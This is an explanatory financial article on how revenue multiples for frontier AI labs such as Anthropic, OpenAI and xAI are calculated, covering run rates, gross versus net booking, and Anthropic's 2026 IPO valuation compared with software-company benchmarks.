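# Revenue multiples of frontier AI labs: valuation against annualized revenue

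## How is a revenue multiple worked out, and what can an annualized run rate hide?

A revenue multiple, also called the price-to-sales ratio, is a company's valuation divided by its revenue for one year. If a company's shares are worth $100 billion in total and its revenue is $5 billion a year, the multiple is 20. Much of the argument over whether investors pay too much for frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, is about this number. The two biggest companies whose main business is selling such models are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

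A revenue multiple is a company's valuation divided by its yearly revenue. The division is simple, but the revenue figure is hard to choose when a company's sales multiply several times over in a year, because legitimate measures of yearly revenue then differ widely. At its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic was valued at 18.5 times its revenue by one such measure and 327 times by another.

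### Price times shares

A valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. The price can come from a private funding round, in which investors buy new shares from the company; from an employee share sale, in which staff and early backers sell shares they already own and the company gets no cash; or from the stock market, where it changes throughout the day. In each case, a small batch of shares sets the price for all the rest. When Anthropic went public, the company and some existing holders sold 1.127 billion ordinary shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026). Those were about 6% of the shares counted in the headline valuation of $1.5 trillion.

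A post-money valuation includes the cash investors have just put in, and a pre-money valuation leaves it out. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at $965 billion post-money, so the pre-money figure was $900 billion. Using the post-money figure makes the revenue multiple 7% higher.

The share count can shift it far more. A basic count covers existing shares. A fully diluted count adds those that will be created when employees use their stock options and holders of convertible notes swap them for stock. In its filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic still expected a price of $70 to $78 a share. At the top of that range, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) valued the company at $1.02 trillion on the basic count, while *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion* (Phalippou, 2026) valued it at $1.4 trillion fully diluted. The $1.5 trillion at the final price is also fully diluted, according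 to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (Inquisitr, 2026), which cites Axios. On the basic count it would be roughly $1.09 trillion, and any multiple would drop by more than a quarter. The diluted count is the safer guide for a buyer because people with options and notes claim their shares when the price is high.

Analysts of established companies often prefer enterprise value, which is the market value of the shares plus debt minus cash. Anthropic has enough cash for the difference to matter. In *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, Kedrosky (2026) counted $112 billion of cash and $19 billion of short-term investments at the end of June, and the listing then brought in about $118 billion more.

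The older price-to-earnings ratio is only useful when a company has earnings. Anthropic made a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, mostly because of the way it accounts for its convertible notes (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), so its price-to-earnings ratio would be meaningless. A revenue multiple avoids this problem because revenue is always positive. But the multiple does not account for gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, so a dollar of revenue that costs 30 cents to serve counts the same as one that costs 90 cents. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026), Aswath Damodaran, who teaches finance at New York University, describes the labs as "priced" off figures such as run rates. He distinguishes this from valuing them, which means estimating the growth, profits, risk and reinvestment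 of the business itself.

### Run rate, ARR and the revenue in the books

Recognized revenue is what a company books for a past period under accounting rules. Trailing revenue is the recognized revenue of the last twelve months, and forward revenue is a forecast for the next twelve. A run rate is the revenue from a recent short period, often a month, scaled up to a year.

The run rate grew out of annual recurring revenue, or ARR, an older and more trusted measure. *AI valuations are verging on the unhinged* (2025) explains that companies renting out software calculated ARR by multiplying a typical month's subscription revenue by 12, and that the result was reliable because often fewer than 5% of customers left in a year. The article reports that AI startups often lose more than 20% of their customers, and that some charge by usage, which is harder to predict than the number of subscribers.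 In the article, Jamin Ball of the investment firm Altimeter Capital joked that ARR should be called ERR, for "experimental run rate". The press and the labs' own investors still use "ARR" and "run rate" almost interchangeably.

Anthropic defines its annualized run rate in its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) extracts the formula, which is 28 days of usage fees times 13, plus monthly subscriptions times 12. (Thirteen times 28 is 364, a day short of a year.) Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews had published the same formula from an unnamed source in May, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), so Anthropic does not seem to have invented it for the listing. Anthropic left the figure blank until the second amendment to the prospectus on 10 November, which gave it as about $81 billion as of 31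 October. In warnings listed by Ehsan, Anthropic says the figure does not replace accounting revenue, is not a forecast and has not been independently verified. It also warns that holidays can swing the figure, and that it can include money from customers later found to be breaking Anthropic's usage rules.

OpenAI's method is less clear. The Financial Times established that OpenAI counts only its own share of sales through cloud partners, while Anthropic counts the whole sale. *Annualized Enron Rate* (Zitron, 2026) reproduces the passage, which leaves open which days OpenAI annualizes. In the summer of 2025, two outlets reported OpenAI run rates of $12 billion and $13 billion within days of each other. Ed Zitron, a persistent critic of AI finances, suspected in his newsletter Where's Your Ed At that OpenAI was extrapolating from the customers it had on a chosen day. He may be right, but the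 gap could also come from two reporters relying on different unnamed sources.

### Converting a run rate into revenue

For a lab that grows smoothly, a little calculus connects the run rate with trailing and forward revenue. Suppose the run rate grows by a factor G every year, and call today's value R. At a time t, measured in years from now, the run rate is R·G^t, and the revenue of a short moment dt is R·G^t·dt. A year's revenue is the area under that curve. The integral of G^t is G^t / ln G, where ln is the natural logarithm. Taking it over the past year (t from −1 to 0) and the coming year (t from 0 to 1) gives:

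Trailing revenue = R (1 − 1/G) / ln G

Forward revenue = R (G − 1) / ln G

Forward revenue is exactly G times trailing revenue, as it should be. When G is close to 1, both come out close to R, which is why hardly anyone quarrels over the basis of a multiple for a mature company. At the growth rates of AI labs the three numbers separate fast. Here is a price of 20 times run rate, restated:

| Yearly growth factor G | Multiple of trailing revenue | Multiple of run rate | Multiple of forward revenue |
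|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| 2 | 28 | 20 | 14 |
| 3 | 33 | 20 | 11 |
| 10 | 51 | 20 | 5 |

The trailing column describes the past, while the forward column depends on the guess that G will hold for another year. The formula also applies when sales fall. If sales halved over the coming year, a buyer at 20 times run rate would have paid about 28 times forward revenue.

Anthropic's 2025 revenue is a decent test of the formula because the company's prospectus includes the actual figure. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during the year. With R = 9 and G = 9, the formula gives 8 / ln 9, or about $3.6 billion of revenue for the year. Recognized revenue was $4.585 billion, according to the research firm Sacra, which took the figure from the prospectus,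 so the formula's estimate was almost $1 billion too low.

Most of the estimate's shortfall comes from assuming smooth growth. A run rate that grows at a constant percentage rate from $1 billion to $9 billion over the year passes $3 billion at midyear. Anthropic's was already $4 billion in July 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, and press reports put it at $5 billion by the end of that month. Because growth came early, the later months started from a higher level. Applying the same formula to three periods separately ($1 billion to $4 billion by the end of June, $4 billion to $5 billion in July, and $5 billion to $9 billion by December) raises the estimate to $4.3 billion.

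Some of the remainder probably arises because the $9 billion was a minimum. Anthropic recognized $1.382 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and about $2.04 billion in the fourth. If revenue kept growing at that pace, the run rate at New Year would be nearer $10 billion, which raises the estimate to about $4.4 billion. The last $150 million or so is noise, because the press dates these figures loosely. You and Bye themselves warn against taking calculations based on them literally.

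The formula can also miss in the other direction. 董, in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, cites Bloomberg's reporting that in October 2026 OpenAI expected about $35 billion of revenue for the year and a year-end run rate near $70 billion. OpenAI had begun the year with a run rate of roughly $21 billion, so smooth growth would have meant about $41 billion of revenue. Its plan put much of the growth late in the year, and the run rate was only about $50 billion in October.

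### One price on five bases

Anthropic sold shares on 18 November 2026 at a fully diluted valuation of $1.5 trillion, which can be divided by each of the revenue figures a reader might meet. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives revenue of $16.956 billion for the third quarter and $16.286 billion for the first half. The trailing figure adds revenue from the last quarter of 2025 to the $33.2 billion from the first nine months of 2026.

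| Revenue basis | Yearly revenue | Multiple at $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate, 31 October 2026 | $81bn | 18.5 |
| Third quarter of 2026, times four | $67.8bn | 22 |
| Trailing revenue to 30 September 2026 | $35.3bn | 43 |
| First half of 2026, doubled | $32.6bn | 46 |
| Recognized revenue for 2025 | $4.6bn | 327 |

On the same day, a bull can correctly put Anthropic's valuation at under 19 times revenue and a bear can put it at over 300 times, because they use revenue from different periods. The bear's multiple, based on 2025 revenue, is close to useless here because Anthropic took in almost four times that amount in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Doubling revenue from the first half of 2026 also understates the current pace, though by less, since the second quarter supplied $11.6 billion of that half's $16.3 billion.

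Four times third-quarter revenue is probably the best single basis of the five. It includes only recognized revenue, and three months of data smooth out an unusual week or a holiday. The run rate is 19% higher mainly because it reflects revenue in October, whereas the quarterly average reflects revenue around mid-August.

### What a month of sales leaves out

A 28-day window is so short that one good month can greatly change the estimate of growth. Ehsan calculates that Anthropic's run rate was about $71 billion at the end of September, which makes October's rise 14%. The run rate had risen only 9% over the previous two months, from a reported $65 billion at the end of July. If October's pace continued for a year, sales would grow almost fivefold; at the pace of August and September, they would grow by 70%. With those growth factors, the forward formula puts the $1.5 trillion price at about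 8 or about 14 times forward revenue, and the run rate alone is not enough to tell which is closer.

The slowdown may have temporary causes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer quarter, and thinks Anthropic's models had compared poorly with rivals' for a while. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, and October's figure fits that, though it is only one month. Recognized revenue had grown 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, then 47% from the second to the third. A reader who saw only the latest run rate would miss that sharp slowdown.

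An annualized run rate can also hide how much of the revenue may not recur. About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from customers who pay by usage, Kedrosky notes, and more than 80% of third-quarter revenue came from models that Anthropic had released within the previous six months. Unlike subscribers, who have to cancel, usage customers can reduce revenue in the next 28-day window just by sending fewer requests or sending them to a cheaper competitor, without breaking a contract. Multiplying 28 days of such sales by 13 assumes that customers will keep choosing these new models month after month.

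Anthropic replies that its customers stay and spend more. Its prospectus reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers of a year ago now spend about nine times what they spent then. Over the same period, the number of customers worth at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900. This growth answers the worry about experiments, since companies that were merely trying Claude out would not have behaved like this. But the figures come from a boom, and retention matters most in a slump. A net figure can also hide departures, because a few customers who greatly increase their spending can make up for many who leave. Damodaran says the stickiness of these customers has not yet been fully tested and thinks spending on AI agents may prove cyclical. He also points out that the top five customers bring in 25% of revenue, so losing an average-sized one of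 the five would cut revenue by about 5%.

Finally, a private company can announce a run rate after a strong month and stay quiet after a weak one, whereas a listed company has to report every quarter. Zitron repeats a story from another newsletter, Irrational Analysis, that two versions of Anthropic's July 2026 run rate were circulating, one based on the usual 28 days and a higher one that multiplied revenue from the single day of 31 July by 365. The newsletter's writer admits to not remembering either number, so this is gossip, but an outsider could not have ruled it out from the July announcement. The prospectus was better in this respect, because Anthropic had named 31 October as the date of its run rate in a filing that still left the figure blank.

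### Zitron's reconstruction against the prospectus

Zitron had made the fullest case against these numbers in August 2025. In Where's Your Ed At, he argued that a run rate is just one month's revenue multiplied by 12, that it ignores churn and the school calendar, and that companies leak it so that readers will mistake it for a year's revenue. To estimate actual revenue, he divided every run rate reported in the press by 12, filled in the missing months by assuming compound growth between the known ones, and added up the months. For January to July 2025, he got about $5.3 billion for OpenAI and about $1.5 billion for Anthropic. He dismissed a report that Anthropic might reach a $9 billion run rate by the end of the year, saying the number was leaked to help with fundraising. He also believed growth was slowing at both companies.

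The prospectus closely supports Zitron's total for Anthropic's revenue through July 2025. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic recognized $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025. July, at a run rate between $4 billion and $5 billion, would add roughly $0.4 billion, bringing the total to between $1.5 billion and $1.6 billion, almost exactly what Zitron had. But he built that total entirely from the leaked run rates, so if the total was right, the leaks were about right too.

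His forecast was wrong. Anthropic passed the $9 billion he had ridiculed, and its 2025 revenue exceeded the "optimistic" $4 billion projection he had doubted. Treating July's $4 billion run rate as the total for the year, the mistake he warned against, would have underestimated that revenue.

By October 2026 he was arguing more sharply that usage sales are not recurring at all and that a company annualizes "the best period possible". The first claim holds, for the reasons above. The accounts suggest that the second is too harsh on Anthropic. Third-quarter revenue times four is $67.8 billion, which is between the $65 billion run rate reported for July and the $71 billion that Ehsan derives for the end of September. If Anthropic had inflated the July figure by picking an unusually strong period, the annualized quarter should have been well below $65 billion.

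In *Exit Liquidity* (2026), written after the prospectus appeared, Zitron shifts his criticism to Anthropic's costs, especially more than $430 billion of obligations that the company cannot cancel. He argues that the company going public is a different business from the one in the second-quarter accounts. This argument is stronger than his earlier one because a revenue multiple leaves out costs, however it is calculated. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose 47%, which would have cut its multiple by about a third at a constant share price. Over the same period, an operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because Anthropic had rented $5 billion of computing power at short notice and took a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations.

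## What multiples have OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others been given?

OpenAI employees sold shares in October 2025 at a price that valued the company at 38 times its annualized revenue. In November 2026, new investors paid 25 times. Anthropic's multiple fell from 37 in September 2025 to 18.5 at its listing in November 2026. xAI had the highest multiple of the three in February 2026, at either 78 or 500, depending on which revenue counts as its own.

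### Matching each price with its revenue

A private company's valuation is fixed between funding rounds while its run rate keeps changing, so a multiple is only meaningful if both figures come from about the same date. Anthropic raised money in February 2026 at a $380 billion valuation, when its run rate was $14 billion. *Ranking the AI Giants* (Rolfes, 2026), a research note from the private-markets data firm PitchBook, put the resulting multiple at 27. The run rate then rose to $19 billion in March and $30 billion in April, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, and to $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026). Dividing the February valuation by those later run rates gives multiples of 20, 13 and 8. The May round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, which brought the multiple back up to 21.

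OpenAI's multiple of 21 in August 2026 has the same flaw, because it divides a March valuation of $852 billion by a later run rate. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) relays that run rate as just over $40 billion. You and Bye put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate at about $55 billion at the end of March. Anthropic had roughly $30 billion of that, which leaves about $25 billion for OpenAI and a multiple of about 34 for investors in the March round.

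In late September, OpenAI was in early talks to raise at least $30 billion at a pre-money valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to *OpenAI seeks $30bn at a $1.4tn valuation as revenue nears $70bn* (Dina, 2026). AI stocks fell, and the valuation came down to $1.25 trillion. By 6 November, OpenAI had received about $11 billion, and a second portion of up to $9 billion was still open, according to *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026). On 4 December, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI was struggling to raise the rest.

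Accounts differ on whether the $1.25 trillion valuation includes the new money. Ehsan describes it as a pre-money figure, which OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, confirmed on television. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (HedgeCo.Net, 2026) cites the Financial Times for a post-money figure. Because the round is at most $20 billion, the difference changes the multiple by less than 0.5.

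In the table, "gross" run rates include all sales through cloud partners, while "net" run rates include only the lab's share of those sales. The price for Anthropic's listing comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The two September run rates for OpenAI come from successive Axios reports by Mills, *Scoop* (2026) and *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026).

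| Date | Lab | Origin of the price | Valuation | Run rate and basis | Multiple | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2025 | Anthropic | Funding round | $61.5bn | $1bn, gross, from January | 62 | Anthropic's announcement; You and Bye |
| Sep 2025 | Anthropic | Funding round | $183bn | $5bn, gross | 37 | Rolfes; press reports |
| Oct 2025 | OpenAI | Employee share sale | $500bn | $13bn, net, from August | 38 | Rolfes; You and Bye |
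| Feb 2026 | xAI | Takeover by SpaceX | $250bn | $3.2bn, with the social network X | 78 | Rolfes |
| Feb 2026 | xAI | Takeover by SpaceX | $250bn | $0.5bn, without X | 500 | Rolfes |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Funding round | $380bn | $14bn, gross | 27 | Rolfes |
| Feb 2026 | OpenAI | First part of a round | $840bn | $20bn, net | 42 | Rolfes |
| Mar 2026 | OpenAI | Whole round | $852bn | about $25bn, net | 34 | Dina; You and Bye |
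| May 2026 | Anthropic | Funding round | $965bn | $47bn, gross | 21 | Fortune |
| Aug 2026 | OpenAI | March price, newer revenue | $852bn | $40bn, net | 21 | PYMNTS |
| Sep 2026 | OpenAI | Price sought | $1.4tn | $70bn, gross | 20 | Dina; Mills |
| Sep 2026 | OpenAI | Price sought | $1.4tn | $50bn, net | 28 | Dina; Mills |
| Nov 2026 | OpenAI | First part of a round | $1.25tn | $50bn, net | 25 | Ehsan; Mills |
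| Nov 2026 | Anthropic | Stock market listing | $1.5tn | $81bn, gross | 18.5 | EconoTimes; Anthropic's prospectus |

Two of the 2025 multiples are too high because the revenue figures predate the valuations. Interpolating between the January and midyear figures gives Anthropic a run rate of around $1.6 billion in early March, which lowers its multiple from 62 to about 39. The same method gives OpenAI a run rate of about $15.5 billion at the time of the October share sale, for a multiple of about 32.

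### Anthropic's first two weeks on the stock market

Once a company lists, its price changes every second and the problem reverses: the revenue figure is now the one standing still. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, 34% above the offer price, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) notes that they briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. They closed that day at just over $97, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, gives the range since then. Here are those prices against the same $81 billion run rate of 31 October, using the fully diluted share count behind the $1.5 trillion:

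| Moment | Share price | Valuation | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer, 18 November | $83.00 | $1.50tn | 18.5 |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $2.02tn | 24.9 |
| First close, 19 November | $97 | $1.75tn | 21.6 |
| Lowest price to 2 December | $73.85 | $1.33tn | 16.5 |
| 25 November | $81.91 | $1.48tn | 18.3 |
| Highest price to 2 December | $115.10 | $2.08tn | 25.7 |
| Afternoon of 2 December | $109.92 | $1.99tn | 24.5 |

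A buyer at the highest price paid 56% more for each dollar of the same revenue than a buyer at the lowest. The multiple rose by six points in the last week alone. To reverse that rise, the run rate would have to grow by 34%, which would take more than two months even at October's pace of 14% a month.

Some of the movement had little to do with Anthropic's business. Stan notes that US share indexes hit seven-month lows on the day of its debut. The late rally came around the time the shares joined a large-company index, which obliges funds that track the index to buy them. The 18.5 multiple reflects a price set in a weak November market, so it isn't the market's settled opinion. Two weeks later, the shares were back at the $2 trillion valuation investors had originally hoped for.

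### xAI and the smaller labs

xAI's last price as a separate company was $230 billion, in a funding round in January 2026. On 2 February SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, took it over at $250 billion. Rolfes divides that by $3.2 billion of estimated revenue and gets 78, but most of the $3.2 billion came from X, the social network that xAI had bought in March 2025. On its own, xAI's business of selling access to Grok brought in about $500 million, which fits You and Bye's remark that it was running below $1 billion a year before the takeover. Hence the 500.

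The multiple of 500 is too high because it counts X in the price but not in the revenue. xAI had valued X at $33 billion. Subtracting that leaves $217 billion for the AI business, or about 434 times revenue. Even the adjusted figure relies on a price that is a weak measure of value, because SpaceX paid in its own shares and Musk controlled both companies.

xAI's revenue multiple can't be calculated directly after the takeover. SpaceX went public in June 2026, and its share price covers rockets, satellite internet, X and Grok together. An analyst could assign part of SpaceX's market value to xAI and divide it by Grok's sales, but the result would depend mostly on how the analyst split up the company. xAI made up a fifth of the combined $1.25 trillion valuation at the merger, and the share price doesn't show whether investors still value it at that proportion.

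You and Bye also put the French lab Mistral and the Chinese labs below $1 billion of yearly revenue. Mistral raised money in September 2025 at a valuation of €11.7 billion, or about $14 billion, so its multiple was at least 14 and probably much higher. The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 at very roughly $6.5 billion each. Each had 2024 revenue of less than $50 million, which implies a multiple of more than 130, though using year-old revenue overstates the multiple for a fast-growing company.

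Safe Superintelligence, a lab that Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving his post as OpenAI's chief scientist, had no revenue when investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025. Rolfes enters its multiple as infinity, though division by zero is undefined. A little revenue wouldn't make the multiple much more useful. At the same valuation, $10 million in sales next year would give a multiple of 3,200 and $100 million would give 320, with hardly any change in what investors were paying for. They were betting on the researchers and on a small chance of a very large discovery, and current sales don't help in valuing either.

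### How OpenAI's $70 billion became $50 billion

On 29 September 2026 Mills reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later she reported $50 billion. OpenAI hadn't lost any customers in between. According to her sources, somebody had adjusted the higher figure upward to count sales through partners in full, the way Anthropic does. (OpenAI's own year-end target is also near $70 billion, which has added to the confusion.)

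Suppose a company buys $100 of AI usage through a cloud platform such as Amazon's, and the platform keeps $20. A lab that reports gross revenue records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, while a lab that reports net revenue records $80. Both keep $80 and earn the same profit, but if investors value the business at $1,600, the first lab trades at 16 times revenue and the second at 20. Under accounting rules, the method depends on which company is the actual seller to the customer. Anthropic records the full sale because it regards the cloud platforms as distributors of its product, 董 explains. Aswath Damodaran, quoted in the same article, accepts either method as long as a company uses it consistently.

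OpenAI's two figures differ by $20 billion, which should be the amount its partners keep. If partners kept 16% of the sales they handle, those sales would total $125 billion a year, far more than the $70 billion total. Partners would have to keep at least 29% to account for the difference. That is possible, because Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, sells OpenAI's models as its own product and need not settle for a distributor's commission. If partners keep less, the $70 billion included something besides partner sales. According to 董, investors who tried the conversion themselves concluded that they lacked the information to do it accurately.

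The 16% is Anthropic's figure. Wallstreetcn, the Chinese financial site that carries 董's article, reported in September that 47% of Anthropic's revenue depends on Amazon and Google and that 16 cents of each dollar goes to partners. If the 16 cents comes out of every dollar of revenue, Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion shrinks to $68 billion on a net basis. If it comes only out of the dollars that pass through those two clouds, the net figure is about $75 billion. That is enough for a rough comparison at the November prices:

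| Booking method | OpenAI at $1.25tn | Anthropic at $1.5tn |
|---|---|---|
| As each company reports | 25 | 18.5 |
| Both gross | 18 | 18.5 |
| Both net | 25 | 20 to 22 |

On the reported figures, OpenAI looks 35% more expensive than Anthropic. The gap falls to between 14% and 25% if both companies' revenue is counted net of their partners' cut, and disappears if both are counted gross. Net revenue is the better basis for judging a price, because the partners' cut is never available to pay for computing or staff. So OpenAI was probably more expensive in November, but by less than the reported gap. It was also more expensive relative to recognized revenue. EconoTimes puts OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, which annualizes to a multiple of 31, against 22 for Anthropic before any adjustment for how revenue is booked. By 2 December, the rise in Anthropic's shares had closed the gap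 on the reported figures and made Anthropic more expensive than OpenAI on a net basis.

### Is a dollar of Anthropic's revenue worth more?

Rolfes argued in March 2026 that Anthropic's revenue multiple should be higher than OpenAI's, not lower. He estimated that one dollar of Anthropic's revenue was worth roughly $2.20 of OpenAI's. He cited Anthropic's net revenue retention of over 140%, against an estimated 115% at OpenAI, and its multiyear customer contracts, which were longer than OpenAI's. He also pointed out that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses, while about 60% of OpenAI's came from consumers.

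Retention alone can produce a ratio of that size. A dollar that grows 40% a year becomes $3.84 after four years, while one that grows 15% a year becomes $1.75, which gives a ratio of 2.20. Rolfes may not have calculated it this way, but this ratio is sensitive to the retention figures. If OpenAI's retention were 125% instead of 115%, the ratio would drop to about 1.6.

Those figures were weak. OpenAI doesn't publish its retention, and Rolfes inferred its consumer share from a remark by Friar that businesses made up about 40% of sales. By November Friar was describing an even split between consumers and businesses, so that part of the argument is out of date. The argument about contracts also looks doubtful, since most of Anthropic's revenue turned out to come from customers who pay by usage. And if 16 cents of each dollar Anthropic books belongs to partners, the $2.20 falls to $1.85 even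 if everything else is right. In a later note, PitchBook (2026) itself questioned whether Anthropic's retention figure would survive restatement under accounting rules.

The 140% growth figure held up rather well. The 900% in the prospectus is far higher, although nobody could sensibly project it forward for four years. Rolfes was also right about which company's revenue would grow faster. Since he wrote, Anthropic's run rate has risen from $14 billion to $81 billion, and OpenAI's from $20 billion to $50 billion. His $2.20 figure is much harder to defend, and investors have never paid anything like it. If they believed it, Anthropic's multiple would be more than double OpenAI's, but even after the December rally the two were about equal on reported revenue.

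### Did revenue outrun price?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's multiples both fell over the whole period because their run rates grew faster than their valuations. Between September 2025 and the listing, Anthropic's valuation rose about eightfold and its run rate about sixteenfold, so its multiple halved. OpenAI's valuation rose 2.5-fold from October 2025 to November 2026, while its run rate nearly quadrupled.

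OpenAI's multiple didn't move steadily. It rose in the winter of 2025–26, from 38 (or 32, with the interpolated revenue) to 42, because the February round raised the price by 68% and revenue didn't keep up. Its fall from 28 to 25 in the autumn was due entirely to the price. *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (Reuters, 2026) cites two investors who said OpenAI had first asked for $1.5 trillion, which would have been 30 times revenue. Friar disputed that any such figure came from the company.

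OpenAI's run rate has hardly moved since. It was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, and a source told The Wall Street Journal that the company had hoped for more, according to Landymore. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, links the stall to the weak reception of OpenAI's newest model. While the run rate stays flat, OpenAI's multiple can fall only if its valuation falls.

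## How do these multiples compare with those of software companies and the dot-com era?

Anthropic listed at 18.5 times its run rate, while the typical listed software company trades at 4.4 times revenue. Much of that gap comes from comparing two different ratios. Anthropic sold for between 6.5 and 15 times revenue on the measure analysts use for software companies, a range that includes the 11.7 times investors pay for fast-growing software. It looks more expensive compared with earlier stock market listings. Anthropic listed at about 31 times trailing revenue, almost exactly the median for technology companies that went public in 2000.

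### The software yardstick

Altimeter investor Jamin Ball publishes a weekly tally of listed cloud software companies' enterprise value divided by forward revenue. His *Living on a Razors Edge* (27 November 2026) gives a median multiple of 4.4 for all the companies, 27.6 for the five most expensive, and 11.7 for those that analysts expect to grow more than 22% over the next year. Ball says the 22% cutoff is arbitrary. He chose it so that about ten companies would qualify, which means one or two of them can noticeably change the 11.7 median.

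Software companies used to trade at much higher multiples. At the height of the 2021 boom, the overall median in Ball's series was in the high teens, roughly four times what it is now. Interest rates explain part of the fall, since the ten-year US government bond yields 4.9% today against about 1.5% then, and a higher yield makes distant profits worth less. AI probably explains some of it too. Ball writes that a feature a team spent months building can now become a prompt. If investors have marked software companies down because they fear the labs, software multiples are not a neutral benchmark for the labs' multiples.

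### Converting Anthropic's price

Anthropic's multiple of 18.5 isn't comparable with Ball's figures because the company's valuation includes a lot of cash, and because the multiple is based on a run rate rather than a forecast of next year's revenue.

Sacra's *Anthropic* lists $95.6 billion of cash and $36.3 billion of short-term investments at the end of September. CBS News put the proceeds of the listing at $81.3 billion, and the underwriters' extra shares and a private placement brought the total raised to about $118 billion. The cash, investments and money raised add up to roughly $250 billion. The main debt is the convertible notes, which Mowshowitz regards as effectively converted. The fully diluted valuation of $1.5 trillion already includes the noteholders' shares, so adding the notes as debt would count them twice. Subtracting the $250 billion from that valuation gives an enterprise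 value of about $1.25 trillion, leaving aside any smaller borrowings.

Forward revenue is much harder to estimate. A low case of $82 billion is only slightly above October's run rate, while a high case of $193 billion requires revenue to grow at close to October's pace for a whole year. Growth at the slower pace of August and September would give about $107 billion.

| Company or group | Enterprise value ÷ forward revenue |
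|---|---|
| Software, top five | 27.6 |
| Anthropic, forward revenue of $82bn | 15.2 |
| Software growing more than 22% | 11.7 |
| Anthropic, forward revenue of $107bn | 11.7 |
| Anthropic, forward revenue of $193bn | 6.5 |
| Software growing 15% to 22% | 6.0 |
| Software, all | 4.4 |
| Software growing less than 15% | 3.4 |

The match at 11.7 is a coincidence. But it means that if Anthropic only kept up its late-summer pace, investors at the listing paid the usual revenue multiple for fast-growing software companies, even though Anthropic was growing several times faster. At the 2 December share price, the three Anthropic figures rise to 21, 16 and 9.

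If OpenAI's run rate stays flat at $50 billion, its November valuation would be 25 times forward revenue before subtracting cash, close to the multiples of the five most highly valued software companies relative to revenue.

### Adjusting for growth

A growth-adjusted multiple is the revenue multiple divided by the growth rate in percent. A lower score means investors pay less for each point of growth. In Ball's version, a company at 20 times forward revenue that analysts expect to grow 100% scores 0.2. A software company with a multiple of 11.7 and 25% growth scores 0.47. In the low case, Anthropic's forward revenue is 132% above its trailing revenue of $35.3 billion, which gives a score of 0.12. In the high case, the score is 0.015.

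This measure misleadingly makes Anthropic look extremely cheap. The low case assumes almost no growth from October onward. Nearly all of its 132% growth has already happened, and it appears in the figure because trailing revenue is so far below the run rate. A lab that had stopped growing would still score four times better than the software company. The forward multiple also already includes next year's growth, so dividing by that growth counts it twice.

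In *AI at Discount*, the venture investor Tunguz (2026) put Anthropic in May at 17 times forward revenue with 165% growth. He put the data-analysis company Palantir at 49 times with 62% growth, and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare at 23 times with 29%. Dividing each multiple by the percentage growth rate gives 0.10 for Anthropic and 0.79 for both Palantir and Cloudflare. Tunguz attributed Anthropic's discount to its large capital needs, uncertain profits, erratic growth and the risk of regulation.

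His inputs have proved inaccurate, though the errors mostly help his argument. He assumed $20 billion of trailing revenue, when the true figure was closer to half that. He also assumed $50 billion of forward revenue, but Anthropic is on course to take in about that much in the last nine months of 2026 alone. Even with no growth after October, its revenue for the twelve months from May would be about $70 billion. Buyers at the price he used were therefore paying about 12 times forward revenue, not 17.

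Databricks, which sells software for storing and analyzing data, is a closer comparison because investors also price it on a run rate. PitchBook's *OpenAI* (2026) gives it a multiple of 24.8 in July, above Anthropic's 20.5. Morningstar's *Which of the 3 giant AI IPOs should you buy?* puts its growth at 65%, which makes its growth-adjusted multiple 0.38 (24.8 divided by 65). Morningstar also reports that Databricks was already generating spare cash, which the growth-adjusted multiple doesn't take into account.

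### What the computing bill leaves

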